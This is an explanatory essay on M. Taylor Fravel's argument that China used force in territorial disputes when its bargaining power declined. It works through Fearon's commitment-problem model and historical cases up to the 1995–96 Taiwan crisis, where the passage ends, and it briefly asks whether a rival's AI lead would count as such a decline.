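# Declining bargaining power and China's use of force, and whether a rival's lead in AI would count as decline

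## What did studies of China's territorial disputes find?

Since its founding in 1949, the People's Republic of China has disputed territory with all fourteen of its current land neighbors. It has also had disputes with Britain over Hong Kong, Portugal over Macao, the Nationalist government on Taiwan, and several states over islands in the East and South China Seas. Most of these disputes ended in an agreement. A few led to fighting, including a war with India in 1962 and a clash with the Soviet Union in 1969. Political scientists study this record partly because states have gone to war over territory more often than over any other issue. The disputes over Taiwan and the Japanese-controlled Senkaku Islands remain open, and both could draw in the United States.

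M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist whom MIT lists as director of its Security Studies Program, has written the most systematic account of China's territorial disputes. His article *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005) explains when Beijing offered concessions. *Power Shifts and Escalation* (2008), from the winter 2007/08 issue of the same journal, explains when it used force. His book *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008) combines the two arguments and examines the disputes at length. All three works draw on Chinese-language material, such as party histories and officials' memoirs, much of which earlier scholars did not have.

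By Fravel's count, China was party to 23 territorial disputes between 1949 and 2005. It offered a compromise in 17 and used force in 6, on 16 occasions, taking less than 3 percent of the land it had contested. He argues that Beijing mostly used force when its position in a dispute was getting worse, and mostly compromised when the government was in trouble at home.

### What the counts include

Fravel defines a territorial dispute as conflicting claims by two or more states to own and control the same piece of land. The definition covers islands but excludes disagreements over exclusive economic zones, the belts of sea in which a coastal state has the rights to fish and oil. He counts each dispute separately, so Russia appears three times, for the eastern sector of the border, the western sector, and a pair of strategic river islands.

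Fravel bases his definition of the use of force on the rules of the Correlates of War project, an academic dataset on conflict between states, which count occupying territory or engaging in a blockade, raid, clash or war. He also requires that at least one battalion (several hundred soldiers) or its naval equivalent took part, because he wants only decisions that China's top leaders clearly authorized. He counts a smaller clash between border guards or sea patrols only if China seized disputed land in it.

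These rules leave out some well-known fighting, so the 16 occasions don't cover every time China has fought. Fravel excludes China's 1979 invasion of Vietnam because he judges that Beijing was mainly trying to deter Soviet and Vietnamese expansion in Southeast Asia and had no territorial aim. He also excludes the 1965 clashes on the Indian border because Beijing was supporting Pakistan in its own war with India. He includes the missile tests near Taiwan in 1995–96 but calls them a borderline case. China did not attack Taiwan, but the March 1996 tests effectively blockaded its two key ports.

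The 16 occasions also differ greatly in scale. The 1962 offensive along the Indian border, a series of clashes over coastal islands from 1950 to 1954, and a single ambush on the Soviet border each count as one entry. Statistics would not settle much with so few and such uneven entries. Fravel bases his argument on comparisons between disputes and on the timing of individual decisions within them.

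Fravel says the 3 percent figure is rough. The areas he lists total nearly 240,000 square kilometers, more than half of it on the Indian border, so 3 percent would be about 7,000. Most of the land China gained by force was also on that border, including several thousand square kilometers gained in the late 1950s. He does not count the Chinese army's move into part of the area in 1950 as a use of force, because the two countries had not yet defined their competing claims. Counting it would give a higher figure.

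China both offered compromises and used force, at different times, in its border disputes with India, Vietnam and the Soviet Union. It used force and never offered a compromise over Taiwan and over the Paracel and Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. It did neither over Hong Kong, Macao and the Senkaku Islands.

By 2005 China had settled 17 disputes and had offered compromises in 17, but the two lists differ. China had offered compromises in its disputes with India and Bhutan without reaching a settlement. It had settled the disputes over Hong Kong and Macao without compromising over the territory, because Britain and Portugal agreed to hand them back.

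### Frontiers, homeland and islands

Fravel sorts the disputes by what he calls China's ethnic geography. Han Chinese make up more than 90 percent of the population and live mostly in the area that stretches inland from the coast, which is about 40 percent of the land. Tibetans, Mongols, Uighurs and other minorities live in the remaining 60 percent, which surrounds the Han core and includes most of the land border.

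Frontier disputes concern that border. Earlier Chinese dynasties had governed the regions along it only indirectly, through local leaders, and the new state was weak there. Its main aim was to hold the regions it already claimed, and gaining territory beyond them mattered much less.

Homeland disputes concern Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao, the Han areas that the Communist Party did not control in 1949. Fravel regards these disputes as basically nonnegotiable for Beijing, because the Party has tied its legitimacy to national unification.

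Offshore island disputes concern small islands, rocks and reefs, mostly far from the mainland. These are valuable because they carry rights to the surrounding waters and can be used as outposts. Maintaining a claim to them takes little effort.

Sorting both of Fravel's datasets by kind of dispute gives the following picture.

| Kind of dispute | Number | Compromise offered | Settled by 2005 | Force used | Occasions of force |
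|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 16 | 16 | 14 | 3 | 8 |
| Homeland | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Offshore island | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All | 23 | 17 | 17 | 6 | 16 |

China offered to compromise at least once in every frontier dispute. Outside the frontier, it did so in only one of seven disputes, when it transferred White Dragon Tail Island, in the Gulf of Tonkin, to North Vietnam in 1957. Its concessions on land were often large. China received 6 percent of the disputed land in its settlement with Nepal, 18 percent with Burma and 29 percent with Mongolia, though it received 60 percent with Pakistan. China has compromised far more often than it has fought, but mostly over land borders. This record offers little reassurance about Taiwan or the Senkakus, where Beijing has never offered to compromise.

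### Delay, compromise and escalation

At any given time, a government with a territorial claim can delay, compromise or escalate. Delaying means doing no more than declaring the claim publicly or holding talks without offering anything. Compromising means offering to divide the contested land or to drop part of the claim. Escalating means threatening or using force. Fravel's 16 occasions include only uses of force, not threats alone.

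Delay is usually the least damaging of these options. A government that escalates may lose the battle or start a spiral of hostility that it cannot stop, and one that gives up land may face a backlash at home. Waiting avoids both risks, and it particularly suits a state that already holds most of the disputed land, since its control tends to strengthen over time. But an unresolved claim sours relations with the neighbor, which limits trade and security cooperation, and if the border is militarized, the state has to pay for the troops.

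Earlier research was better at identifying which disputes turn violent than at explaining when a government stops waiting and uses force. Taiwan, for example, has always been China's most important territorial dispute, and China has always been able to strike at Taiwan or the smaller islands it holds. Beijing's authoritarian government has also faced few institutional checks on using force. These conditions held in quiet years as well as in 1954, 1958 and 1995, when Beijing started major crises, so they cannot explain why the crises began when they did.

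### Two results about two kinds of security

Fravel defines a state's bargaining power in a territorial dispute narrowly, as the share of the contested land it holds and its ability to project military force over all of that land. He found that Chinese leaders became more likely to fight when they saw this power falling relative to the opponent's, either to take land or to show that they would defend their claim. On land, they fought India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, the neighbors with armies strong enough to threaten China's hold, but did not fight much weaker neighbors. Elsewhere, they used force in disputes where China held little or none of the territory. Fravel claims that decline explains most of China's uses of force, but concedes that it does not explain, for example, the assaults on Vietnamese hilltops in the early 1980s.

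Fravel finds that China's compromises clustered around four episodes of regime insecurity, his term for an internal threat, such as a revolt or a crisis of legitimacy, to the state's control of territory or the government's survival. The episodes were the Tibetan revolt of 1959, the famine and economic collapse that followed the Great Leap Forward (Mao's campaign of forced industrialization and collective farming), the Tiananmen protests of 1989, and separatist violence in Xinjiang in the 1990s. At such moments, a quiet border and a cooperative neighbor, which could close its side of the border to rebels, mattered more to Beijing than the disputed land. Fravel also lists three compromises that no internal threat explains.

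Fravel found that China generally fought when its position in a dispute was eroding and offered compromises when its government was insecure at home. The common summary that Beijing compromised when it was secure is close to the reverse of the second finding, because it confuses security at home with security in the dispute. When China made its offers, it typically had a strong army on the border and already held most of the disputed land along much of its frontier. This strength made concessions less risky, since neighbors were less likely to read them as weakness. But it changed little from decade to decade while the offers came in bursts, so it cannot explain their timing.

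The events of 1962 make it hard to treat the two kinds of security as a single scale. China was recovering from famine and facing unrest in Xinjiang. It made large concessions to Mongolia and North Korea, and that same autumn it attacked India, which had been setting up new posts on disputed ground. China had the same trouble at home in all three disputes, but India was the only opponent that was advancing.

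### Why the finding surprised scholars

Fravel found that China usually used force in a territorial dispute when its relative power in that dispute was falling. By contrast, an influential school of thought going back to A.F.K. Organski's *World Politics* (1958) expects the rising state to attack, because it grows strong enough to challenge arrangements it dislikes. The record also fits badly with offensive realism, the theory that states exploit military superiority whenever the consequences for them are acceptable. China's power grew quickly in the 1990s, yet it compromised in eight disputes that decade. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan were newly independent and too weak to resist pressure, but Beijing settled with each of them for well under half of the land it had claimed.

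The People's Republic accepted the general boundaries set by what Chinese call the unequal treaties everywhere except Hong Kong and Macao. Nationalism was another reason to expect a harder line, because China had lost large areas in the nineteenth century through these treaties, which foreign powers often imposed after military defeats. The finding about compromise also conflicts with the diversionary theory of war, which holds that leaders with problems at home pick fights abroad to rally the public. Fravel proposes that domestic conflict can instead produce a "diversionary peace".

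Fravel's argument concerns China's position in particular disputes, which can weaken even as the country grows stronger overall. In the mid-1990s China's economy and armed forces were growing, but Beijing saw Taiwan moving toward formal independence with what looked like American encouragement. Fravel's evidence stops in 2005, when China's navy was much weaker than it is today, so his finding that China had not become more aggressive as it grew stronger covers only the early part of its rise.

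The reasoning behind the result about force comes from research on preventive war. The political scientist Jack Levy, whose definition Fravel adopts, uses the term for a war that a state fights now because it fears having to fight later in worse conditions. A preemptive war responds to an attack that leaders believe is imminent. The two call for different evidence. To show preemption, a historian would look for signs that leaders expected the enemy to strike within days or hours. To show a preventive motive, the historian would need evidence only that leaders disliked the trend and thought waiting would be worse for them than acting. Many of China's 16 uses of force were far smaller than a war (shelling an island, occupying a reef), but Fravel argues that the motive was usually preventive.

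The same reasoning raises questions about artificial intelligence. If the United States gained a clear lead in the most capable AI systems and in using them for military and economic purposes, would China's bargaining power fall in a dispute such as the one over Taiwan? Would Chinese leaders see the lead as a loss of bargaining power, and would they have any means of acting on it?

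## Why would a state fight because its position is getting worse?

A government whose position in a dispute is getting worse has a reason to fight that its opponent lacks, because waiting will leave it with less bargaining power. Fravel gives the example of Pakistan's attack on India in 1965. Both countries claimed Kashmir, and India had been modernizing its army since its 1962 war with China. In Fravel's account, this threatened to shift the military balance in Kashmir against Pakistan for the long term, and Pakistan attacked before it became too late to strengthen its claim by force. Pakistan's leaders could have had this reason to attack even if they thought their position in 1965 was poor, as long as they expected it to get worse.

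### How a claim weakens

Holding land, one component of bargaining power, helps a state because its opponent would have to fight and take losses to gain control of that land. The other component, the ability to project force over the whole area, helps even a state that holds little of the land, because it can still threaten the rest. Fravel looks at the local military balance here because most states have several security problems and can spare only part of their forces for any one.

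He combines the high and low extremes of each component to get four positions, which he calls dominant, strong, inferior and weak. A state that holds most of the land and can reach all of it with its forces is in the best position, and a state with neither advantage is in the worst. Leaders in a dominant or strong position can expect diplomacy to produce a settlement they like, while those in an inferior or weak position tend to doubt that it will.

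A poor position does not create the motive for force by itself. A state can live with a weak claim for decades if the claim isn't getting any weaker, and often the two sides match each other's moves and nothing much changes. When one side pulls ahead, the other is more likely to conclude that it is losing the dispute. Fravel lists seven things an opponent can do that may give this impression. Four are military:

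1. sending more troops to the disputed area
2. fortifying its positions there
3. adopting a more threatening posture with its forces near the area
4. developing new capabilities for fighting over the area

Three are political:

5. declaring the land part of its own territory, or taking administrative steps to absorb it
6. building roads or other infrastructure that increase its control
7. holding elections or plebiscites to make its claim more legitimate

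Fravel expects the military acts to matter most. The division of the land is often fixed, so the two sides compete mainly over the local military balance. But each side's share can change quickly when some of the land is empty, because the dispute is new and nobody has deployed troops or because the area is hard to police. One side can then occupy the empty land before the other reacts. This is a fait accompli, a one-sided change that the opponent must accept or fight to reverse.

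The political acts fit Fravel's definition less well. An election doesn't move troops or transfer land, so it changes neither component of bargaining power. He includes such acts because they affect how leaders judge the opponent's resolve, and because a state that holds little or none of the land may fear that the existing division will become permanent. Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in July 1974, another of his examples, came less than a week after the Greek junta ordered a coup that installed a president who favored union with Greece. Turkish leaders understandably took that as a loss. Including political acts makes decline depend on leaders' expectations as well as on troops and territory, and expectations are much harder for outsiders to observe.

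The opponent may not intend any of these acts as a threat. A government that fortifies a hill it already holds usually considers this defensive, while a rival that claims the hill sees its own disadvantage becoming permanent. Each side can keep responding to the other until both have many more troops on the border than either wanted.

### What force can achieve

A declining state can use force to seize land and increase the share it holds. Fravel says this is common near the start of a dispute, when both sides are racing to occupy territory. A declining state can also use force to signal resolve, showing the opponent that it will fight for its claim and punish further encroachment. States with an inferior or weak claim do this more often, especially when they can't project power over the entire area. For example, a state that can't invade an island may still be able to shell it.

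Any state may react to decline, but Fravel expects a state with a weaker claim to be more sensitive to the same loss. Two other conditions can magnify the effect. The first is the land's military, economic or symbolic importance. This seldom changes during a dispute, but it can rise if someone discovers oil or minerals there, or if a growing economy makes existing resources more valuable.

The second condition is the presence of other threats, at home or abroad. A government under pressure elsewhere is more likely to assume that its opponent is exploiting its weakness and will keep doing so until stopped. It may also doubt that it can withstand more pressure, or worry that a weak response will set off unrest. Beijing's domestic trouble in 1962 could therefore have made it more willing to fight India.

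Fravel expects force to be most likely when a state is losing bargaining power over important land while facing other threats. It is least likely when the land matters little, bargaining power is stable and the state faces no other threats. In his account, important land and other threats make leaders more sensitive to a decline, so they would not have this effect on a government whose position in the dispute is steady, even if it has many enemies.

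Earlier research on territorial disputes gives the mechanism some support. Fravel cites studies by Paul Hensel and Paul Huth in which the most volatile pairs of states were about equal in military strength, and the somewhat weaker state often used force first. Huth also found that when one state tried to change the status quo, the other was more likely to respond with force. Fravel acknowledges that some studies instead find states more likely to escalate as their relative strength grows.

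### Why the two sides do not make a deal

In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Levy argues that leaders have a motive for preventive war when they perceive that their state's military power and potential are declining relative to a rising adversary's, and fear the consequences. He expects the strength of the motive to depend on how fast leaders think their state is declining, how inferior they expect it to become, how likely they think a later war is, and how likely they are to win now with acceptable losses. Leaders' attitude to risk, their security in office, and the military's political influence also matter.

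Levy is concerned with relative decline, so a state whose own capabilities are growing can still have a preventive motive if its adversary's are growing faster. He treats war as only one possible response to decline, since a state can also look for allies or try to rebuild its strength at home. He hypothesizes that great powers hesitate to rely on allies for long-term security, and that rebuilding at home works better over the long term than the short term.

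Levy and Fravel seem to disagree about how weakness affects a state's use of force. Levy argues that weaker states rarely act on a preventive motive because they have little chance of winning. Fravel argues that states with weaker claims are more likely to use force. Both can be right if the weaker states use limited force to signal resolve and avoid all-out war, which is roughly what Fravel describes.

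Fear of decline doesn't explain war by itself. War harms both sides, so there should be some agreement that both would prefer to fighting. The rising state has particularly good reason to offer one, because it wants to avoid being attacked while it is still weak. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what prevents the two sides from reaching such an agreement.

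His answer is the commitment problem. The rising state can promise generous terms for many years, but no higher authority can enforce the promise. Once it is stronger, it will gain by demanding more. The declining state can foresee this, so it counts only on what it can get now and what it could get later from its weaker position. If these are worth less than fighting today, it fights.

Under this explanation, war can occur even if neither side is malicious, both agree about who is stronger, and each fully understands the other's motives. Fearon also points out that the declining state may fight without expecting an attack, because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to have considerable leverage over Washington.

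### How large a fall makes war worthwhile

In a numerical example based on Fearon's model, two states dispute something that yields 1 unit of value a year. Each state values each year's yield at 0.9 times the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. The winner of a war keeps the whole stream, and war reduces the declining side's payoff by c whether it wins or loses. The declining side would win a war today with probability 0.5, so fighting now is worth 5 − c to it.

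Suppose that its chance of winning will fall by d next year and then stay there. The most the rising side can hand over this year is the whole yield, 1. From next year it will concede just enough to prevent a war, which is what the declining side could then get by fighting, 10(0.5 − d) − c. If that figure is below zero, the declining side would rather accept nothing than fight. So peace is worth at most:

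1 + 0.9 × max(0, 10(0.5 − d) − c)

War is worthwhile for the declining side when 5 − c is larger than this. The table gives the result for several costs.

| Cost of war (c) | Value of war now | Most that peace is worth if no fall is coming | Fall in the chance of winning that makes war worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.6 | more than about 0.067 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.7 | more than about 0.078 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.8 | more than about 0.089 |
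| 4 | 1 | 1.9 | none |

When war costs 1, a drop from a 50 percent chance of winning to about 43 percent is enough to make the declining side fight. Such a small drop can be enough because the loss is permanent, while the rising side can compensate for it only out of this year's yield. If the declining side's chances weren't going to fall, peace would be worth 0.6 more to it than war. Each percentage point of decline reduces that advantage by 0.09, so it is gone after about 6.7 points. Fearon's general condition for war, δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)², gives the same thresholds for costs below 4. Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and next year, δ is the discount factor (0.9 here) and C is the declining side's cost of war.

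If the cost of war is high enough, no shift in power gives the declining side a reason to fight. At a cost of 4, fighting leaves it with 1, which the rising side can hand over this year. Even if the declining side then never got anything again, it would be no worse off than if it had fought. Below that level, extra cost makes little difference in this model. Raising it from 1 to 3 moves the threshold for war by only about two percentage points, because it makes a war next year less attractive as well as a war now. For a government that expects nuclear retaliation, the cost could well be high enough that even a collapse in its prospects would give it no reason to start a war.

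A low chance of winning has the same effect as high costs. If a state had a 20 percent chance of winning a war that cost it 1, it would also expect to end up with 1, so no further decline would make the war worthwhile. This agrees with Levy's view that weaker states rarely fight preventive wars.

Whether small shifts are enough to cause war depends on who makes the offers. In Fearon's model, the rising side makes them and keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) analyzes a version in which the declining side makes the offers and keeps the savings. If the declining side makes the offers in the example and war costs each side 1, the fall has to exceed about 0.27, four times the earlier threshold. In real disputes, neither side usually dictates terms, so the threshold probably lies between the two.

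Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more, from one period to the next, than the two sides would save by not fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. In the original example with a cost of 1, a fall of 20 percentage points makes war worthwhile if it happens in a single year, but never does if it is spread evenly over ten years, because the rising side can then make up for the other side's small loss each year.

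Territory complicates this, because land can itself be a source of military strength. Powell gives the Golan Heights in 1967 as an example. A state that gives up high ground today will be weaker in tomorrow's negotiations and may have to give up more, which could be a reason to fight at once. But Powell reports Fearon's later finding that if the odds of winning change smoothly with the land each side holds, the two states never fight, and the declining side gives up land little by little.

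This is awkward for Fravel because several of his seven signs, such as a new road or a fortified post, are small steps. He answers that when two sides are about equally strong, even small military actions can have large long-term effects. That is plausible where a single post controls a mountain pass, but it would need to be shown in each case.

In *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, Hastey (2020) applies this kind of model to China's maritime disputes and adds the option of a fait accompli. He concludes that the conditions for preventive war are less demanding than earlier models suggested. In his model, any shift in power can also lead a dissatisfied rising state to take something if changing the status quo is easy enough.

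The argument so far concerns wars that settle a dispute, but most of China's uses of force were much smaller. Seizing land fits the commitment problem fairly well, because the state secures a share now that it could not count on getting later. Using force to signal resolve fits better with another of Fearon's explanations for war, which is that leaders have private information about how far they are willing to go. Because they also have an incentive to exaggerate it, rivals have little reason to believe what they say, and fighting may be the only convincing way to show their resolve.

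The difference affects how a rival could prevent a war. If the declining state fears that its rival will break promises later, the rival can limit or give up some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon sees an example of this in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that had gained territory gave something to the others. If the declining state is trying to show resolve, a rival that is already convinced of that resolve can prevent the fight by holding back.

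The two explanations also overlap. Fearon notes that a declining state's bargaining power would not fall if it could commit itself to refuse worse terms next year and fight instead. A reputation for fighting over small encroachments may partly provide that commitment.

### One dispute or the country's whole position?

Thomas Christensen applied preventive logic to China before Fravel did, in *Windows and War* (2006), and Fravel credits him with an important influence on his thinking. Christensen looks at how Chinese leaders read long-term trends. The essay *What Will Drive China to War?* summarizes his argument that the Communist Party goes to war when it sees an opening window of vulnerability around its territory and immediate periphery, or a closing window of opportunity. A window of vulnerability is a period in which a state is becoming more exposed to its enemies, and a window of opportunity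 is a temporary advantage.

Fravel says that he traces the preventive motive to China's bargaining power in a particular conflict, while Christensen traces it to China's overall position in the international system. The contrast is less sharp than this, because the summary of Christensen's argument also mentions China's territory and periphery. Still, the two versions can imply different risks of force at the same moment. If China is growing stronger overall but losing ground over Taiwan, as Beijing believed in the mid-1990s, Fravel would expect a higher risk, while the overall trend would suggest a lower one. If China's economy stagnates and its rivals unite while its position in every dispute holds steady, only Christensen's version implies a higher risk.

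Recent arguments about a stagnating China take the broader view. *China's Closing Window* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, describes a "strategic compression" in which China's long-term ambitions run up against structural limits, leaving it with fewer options and less time. It warns that this could push Beijing into reckless escalation. China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around "Peak China" is a Bad Bet* objects that Chinese leaders explicitly reject the idea that their best days are behind them and think American dominance is waning. The objection is serious because preventive motives depend on what leaders believe. But leaders are unlikely to announce that they expect their country to decline, so their public statements are weak evidence of their private expectations.

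The choice between the two versions matters most for changes outside any territorial dispute, such as a rival's faster economic growth or lead in a new technology. In Christensen's version, such a change can create a motive for war if leaders think it worsens China's long-term position. In Fravel's version, it has to affect the dispute by changing who holds the land or what forces each side can use there, or by making leaders doubt that they can still achieve their claim. New missiles that can reach the Taiwan Strait would count because they could be used to fight over the area. Better civilian industry would not count until it affected the dispute, although leaders who were already losing ground might treat it as one more threat.

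Levy's position lies between the two. In later work, he defines preventive war narrowly, as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power. A war fought in response to a rival's technological lead could meet that definition even if no particular territory was at stake, but only if leaders thought the lead was changing the military balance.

All sixteen of Fravel's cases arose in territorial disputes, so they can't show how China would respond to a loss unrelated to territory. The broader version could draw on wars he leaves out, such as the 1979 invasion of Vietnam. It also fits arguments like the one in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, which uses Fearon's commitment problem to argue that states might fight before one of them develops superintelligent AI. But the broader version is harder to test, because a large country's position depends on dozens of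 trends, and an analyst could find one that was getting worse in almost any year.

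## Do China's sixteen uses of force fit the pattern?

A use of force fits Fravel's argument if the opponent was gaining in that dispute beforehand and something suggests that Chinese leaders acted because of that gain. Nine of China's sixteen uses of force meet this test, four do not, and three are uncertain. The table gives the decline Fravel claims in each case, with a verdict.

| Use of force | Opponent | Decline claimed | Verdict |
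|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–54: clashes over coastal islands | Taiwan | None | Uncertain |
| 1954: shelling of Jinmen | Taiwan | US arms and a coming defense treaty | Fits |
| 1955: seizure of the Dachen Islands | Taiwan | The same, since Beijing planned both together | Fits |
| 1958: shelling of Jinmen and Mazu | Taiwan | More US arms, failed talks | Fits |
| 1959–61: expansion in Aksai Chin | India | Competition for land that neither side held | Does not fit |
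| 1962: offensive along the border | India | 70 new Indian posts | Fits |
| 1967: clashes at Nathu La | India | A larger Indian army, new defenses at the pass | Uncertain |
| 1969: ambush on Zhenbao Island | Soviet Union | Twice as many Soviet divisions, assertive patrols | Fits |
| 1974: seizure of the Crescent Group, Paracels | South Vietnam | Oil surveys there, seizures by others in the Spratlys | Fits |
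| 1980: assault on Luojiapingda Mountain | Vietnam | None | Does not fit |
| 1981: assault on Faka and Koulin Mountains | Vietnam | None | Does not fit |
| 1984: assault on Lao and Zheyin Mountains | Vietnam | None | Does not fit |
| 1986: occupation of Sumdurong Chu | India | An Indian post in a neutral zone | Fits |
| 1988: occupation of six features, Spratlys | Vietnam | Fifteen features taken by rivals since 1980 | Fits |
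| 1994: occupation of Mischief Reef, Spratlys | Philippines | Five more features taken by Vietnam | Uncertain |
| 1995–96: missile tests | Taiwan | Moves toward independence, US support | Fits |

Nine out of sixteen is just enough to support Fravel's claim that decline explains "the majority" of China's uses of force. He concedes that decline does not account for three of the other seven, the assaults on Vietnamese hilltops. He also says that China's reasons for occupying Mischief Reef are indeterminate and that his conclusions about Nathu La are tentative because sources are scarce. The remaining two are the clashes over coastal islands, for which he names no decline, and the expansion in Aksai Chin, where China was gaining land.

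### 1954–55: trying to stop a treaty

After losing the civil war in 1949, the Nationalists held on to Taiwan and several groups of small islands just off the mainland coast. They used these islands to raid the coast and seize ships bound for mainland ports (Godwin and Miller 2013, *China's Forbearance Has Limits*). Beijing needed to take the islands before it could attempt an assault on Taiwan. Both sides therefore had reason to fight over them whichever way the balance of power was moving, and Fravel treats the clashes of 1950–54 as a continuation of the civil war.

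The shelling of Jinmen (also called Quemoy), the largest of these islands, is a much clearer case. Washington and Taipei had signed a military agreement in September 1953, and American deliveries of fighter aircraft rose enough that year to threaten China's chances of controlling the air over the Taiwan Strait. The two governments were also discussing a defense treaty, which Chinese leaders thought would "legalize" the island's separation from the mainland. Such a treaty was a realistic prospect, because the United States had recently signed defense treaties with Australia, New Zealand, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea. The 1954 Geneva Conference divided Vietnam, as the Cold War had already divided Korea and Germany, and Beijing had reason to think China would be next.

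Mao told the Politburo on July 7, 1954, that Taiwan was a long-term problem but that China needed "some measures to destroy the possibility" of a treaty. He complained that the leadership was about six months late in raising the liberation of Taiwan with the public, and said further delay would be a serious political mistake. The Politburo approved a propaganda campaign and told the army to plan the shelling of Jinmen and the capture of the remaining coastal islands, starting with the Dachens in the north. The army meant to begin in early August, but floods held up the artillery and the shelling started on September 3.

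Mao's words are very direct evidence of a preventive motive. He wanted to stop a future change that would make Taiwan harder to recover. He wasn't responding to an expected attack or to a sudden Chinese advantage.

The shelling failed to stop the treaty, which the United States and Taiwan signed on December 2. Godwin and Miller argue that the shelling helped bring it about, because neither President Eisenhower nor Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had favored a treaty at first. Beijing's attempt to halt its decline therefore probably made the decline worse. In Godwin and Miller's view, the same thing happened whenever China used force to coerce Taiwan over the next four decades. These failures don't count against Fravel's explanation, which concerns why leaders use force, not whether it works.

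The treaty was only a partial loss for Beijing. According to *Air Operations in the Taiwan Crisis of 1958* (Van Staaveren, 1962), an official US Air Force history, it protected Taiwan and the nearby Penghu Islands but extended to "other territories" only if both governments agreed. In an exchange of notes on December 10, the Nationalists also accepted that any use of force would be a joint decision, except for self-defense in an emergency. Washington was trying to avoid being drawn into a war by Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, who wanted to retake the mainland.

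In January 1955 Chinese forces captured Yijiangshan, a small island near the Dachens. The United States judged the Dachens indefensible and helped evacuate about 40,000 soldiers and civilians in February, leaving the islands to Beijing. The seizure fits Fravel's pattern because the Politburo had decided on it the previous July. By January, however, the seizure could no longer prevent the treaty, and the coastal islands were a safer target because the treaty did not mention them. Since the shelling and the seizure came from one decision, counting them as two successes for the theory slightly overstates the evidence for it.

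American policy on the Dachens may have contributed to the crisis. Matsumoto, a researcher at Japan's Institute of Developing Economies who used Taiwan's archives, finds that it did, because Washington wavered over whether to defend them. This qualifies Fravel's account but doesn't overturn it, since Beijing could see American support for Taiwan growing and still be unsure how far it went.

### 1958: missiles, failed talks and the Great Leap

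China's position continued to worsen after the treaty. In March 1957 Beijing learned that the United States planned to put Matador missiles on Taiwan. These surface-to-surface missiles could carry a conventional or nuclear warhead up to 600 miles, according to RealClearHistory's *The Crisis That Shaped U.S.'s Taiwan Policy* (2017). American and Nationalist forces held exercises on the island and in the strait that November. In January 1958 reports appeared that Washington might clarify its commitment to defend Jinmen and the other coastal islands. In March Washington merged seventeen military aid agencies into a Taiwan defense command.

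Accounts differ on when the Matadors arrived, which matters because a missile deployed during the crisis could not have caused it. The Hudson Institute says the Air Force installed them in response to the shelling. But Van Staaveren, who worked from the Air Force's own records, writes that a squadron was stationed on Taiwan in February 1958. In June 1957, Taiwan Today's *Missile Units in Taiwan* (1957) reported the missiles' arrival, and *US Air Force Tactical Missiles 1949* (2016) dates the delivery of nuclear warheads to January 1958. The earlier dates are more convincing, and in any case Beijing knew of the plan well over a year before the shelling.

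Although the US deployed Matador missiles, Van Staaveren reports that the number of US Air Force units and personnel in the area fell between the two crises. Newer aircraft, the missiles and a larger Nationalist air force made up for the reduction. The deployment fits the kind of spiral that Fravel describes, because the American side saw the missiles as a reply to China. The 1957 report said that they would offset a Communist military buildup along the coast opposite Taiwan.

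Diplomacy had failed too. Premier Zhou Enlai had proposed "peaceful unification" in 1955, but by late 1957 Chinese leaders had concluded that they could not gain Taiwan through negotiation. China had also been holding regular ambassador-level talks with the United States in Geneva. When the United States replaced its ambassador with a more junior official in December 1957, China took this as a downgrade and suspended the talks.

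Military preparations began the next month, when the air force submitted a plan to move aircraft to bases opposite Taiwan. On April 27, commanders in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan, submitted plans for an artillery blockade of the Jinmen islands. China began shelling Jinmen and Mazu, another island group, on August 23.

Fravel accepts that decline does not explain why Mao went ahead in August. Mao wanted a crisis that would rally the public behind the Great Leap Forward, and the setting of the decision supports this. Wu recalls from his time on the Central Committee, in *Inside Story of the Decision Making during the Shelling of Jinmen*, that the top leaders were meeting at the seaside resort of Beidaihe to discuss industry, and later added the people's communes to the agenda. But Beijing had been preparing an attack since January, and decline explains those preparations better than the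 Great Leap does.

Two days into the shelling, Mao said its main goal was to test American resolve. Majalla's *The Second Taiwan Strait Crisis, Mao and the Middle East* points out that Jinmen was a sensible place for such a test because the defense treaty did not name it. General Lei Yingfu, a planner on the General Staff, recalled that Mao thought China's restraint since 1954 had made it look weak and easily bullied. Both remarks fit Fravel's idea of force as a signal, though testing an opponent's resolve differs slightly from showing one's own.

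Later work using Chinese sources supports the view that Mao's aims were limited. *Mao Zedong and the Taiwan Strait Crises* (2025), which uses military commanders' memoirs, concludes that he never intended to invade Taiwan in either crisis. Kuisong Yang and Sheng Mao, in *Unafraid of the Ghost*, put more weight on Mao's sense of national humiliation, which grew when the American fleet blocked unification. That would help explain why he was so sensitive to American support for Taiwan, but he felt humiliated throughout the decade, so this does not by itself explain why he acted in 1954 and 1958.

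The United States escorted Nationalist supply ships to Jinmen, and American and Chinese forces took care not to fire on each other. Mao ended the crisis when he began to think that Washington might make the Nationalists give up the coastal islands. Beijing would have gained land but lost the physical link between Taiwan and the mainland, and with it part of the case that they were one country. Mao evidently judged China's position by more than its share of the land.

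### 1995–96: a visa and a presidential election

Taiwan was becoming a democracy by the early 1990s, and support there for formal independence rose from 8 percent in 1989 to 27 percent in 1994. President Lee Teng-hui sought wider diplomatic recognition and spoke of Taiwan as a country for the Taiwanese. Beijing thought the United States was encouraging him. In 1992 President George H.W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, the largest arms package since Washington recognized Beijing in 1979. The Clinton administration upgraded its official contacts with Taipei in 1994.

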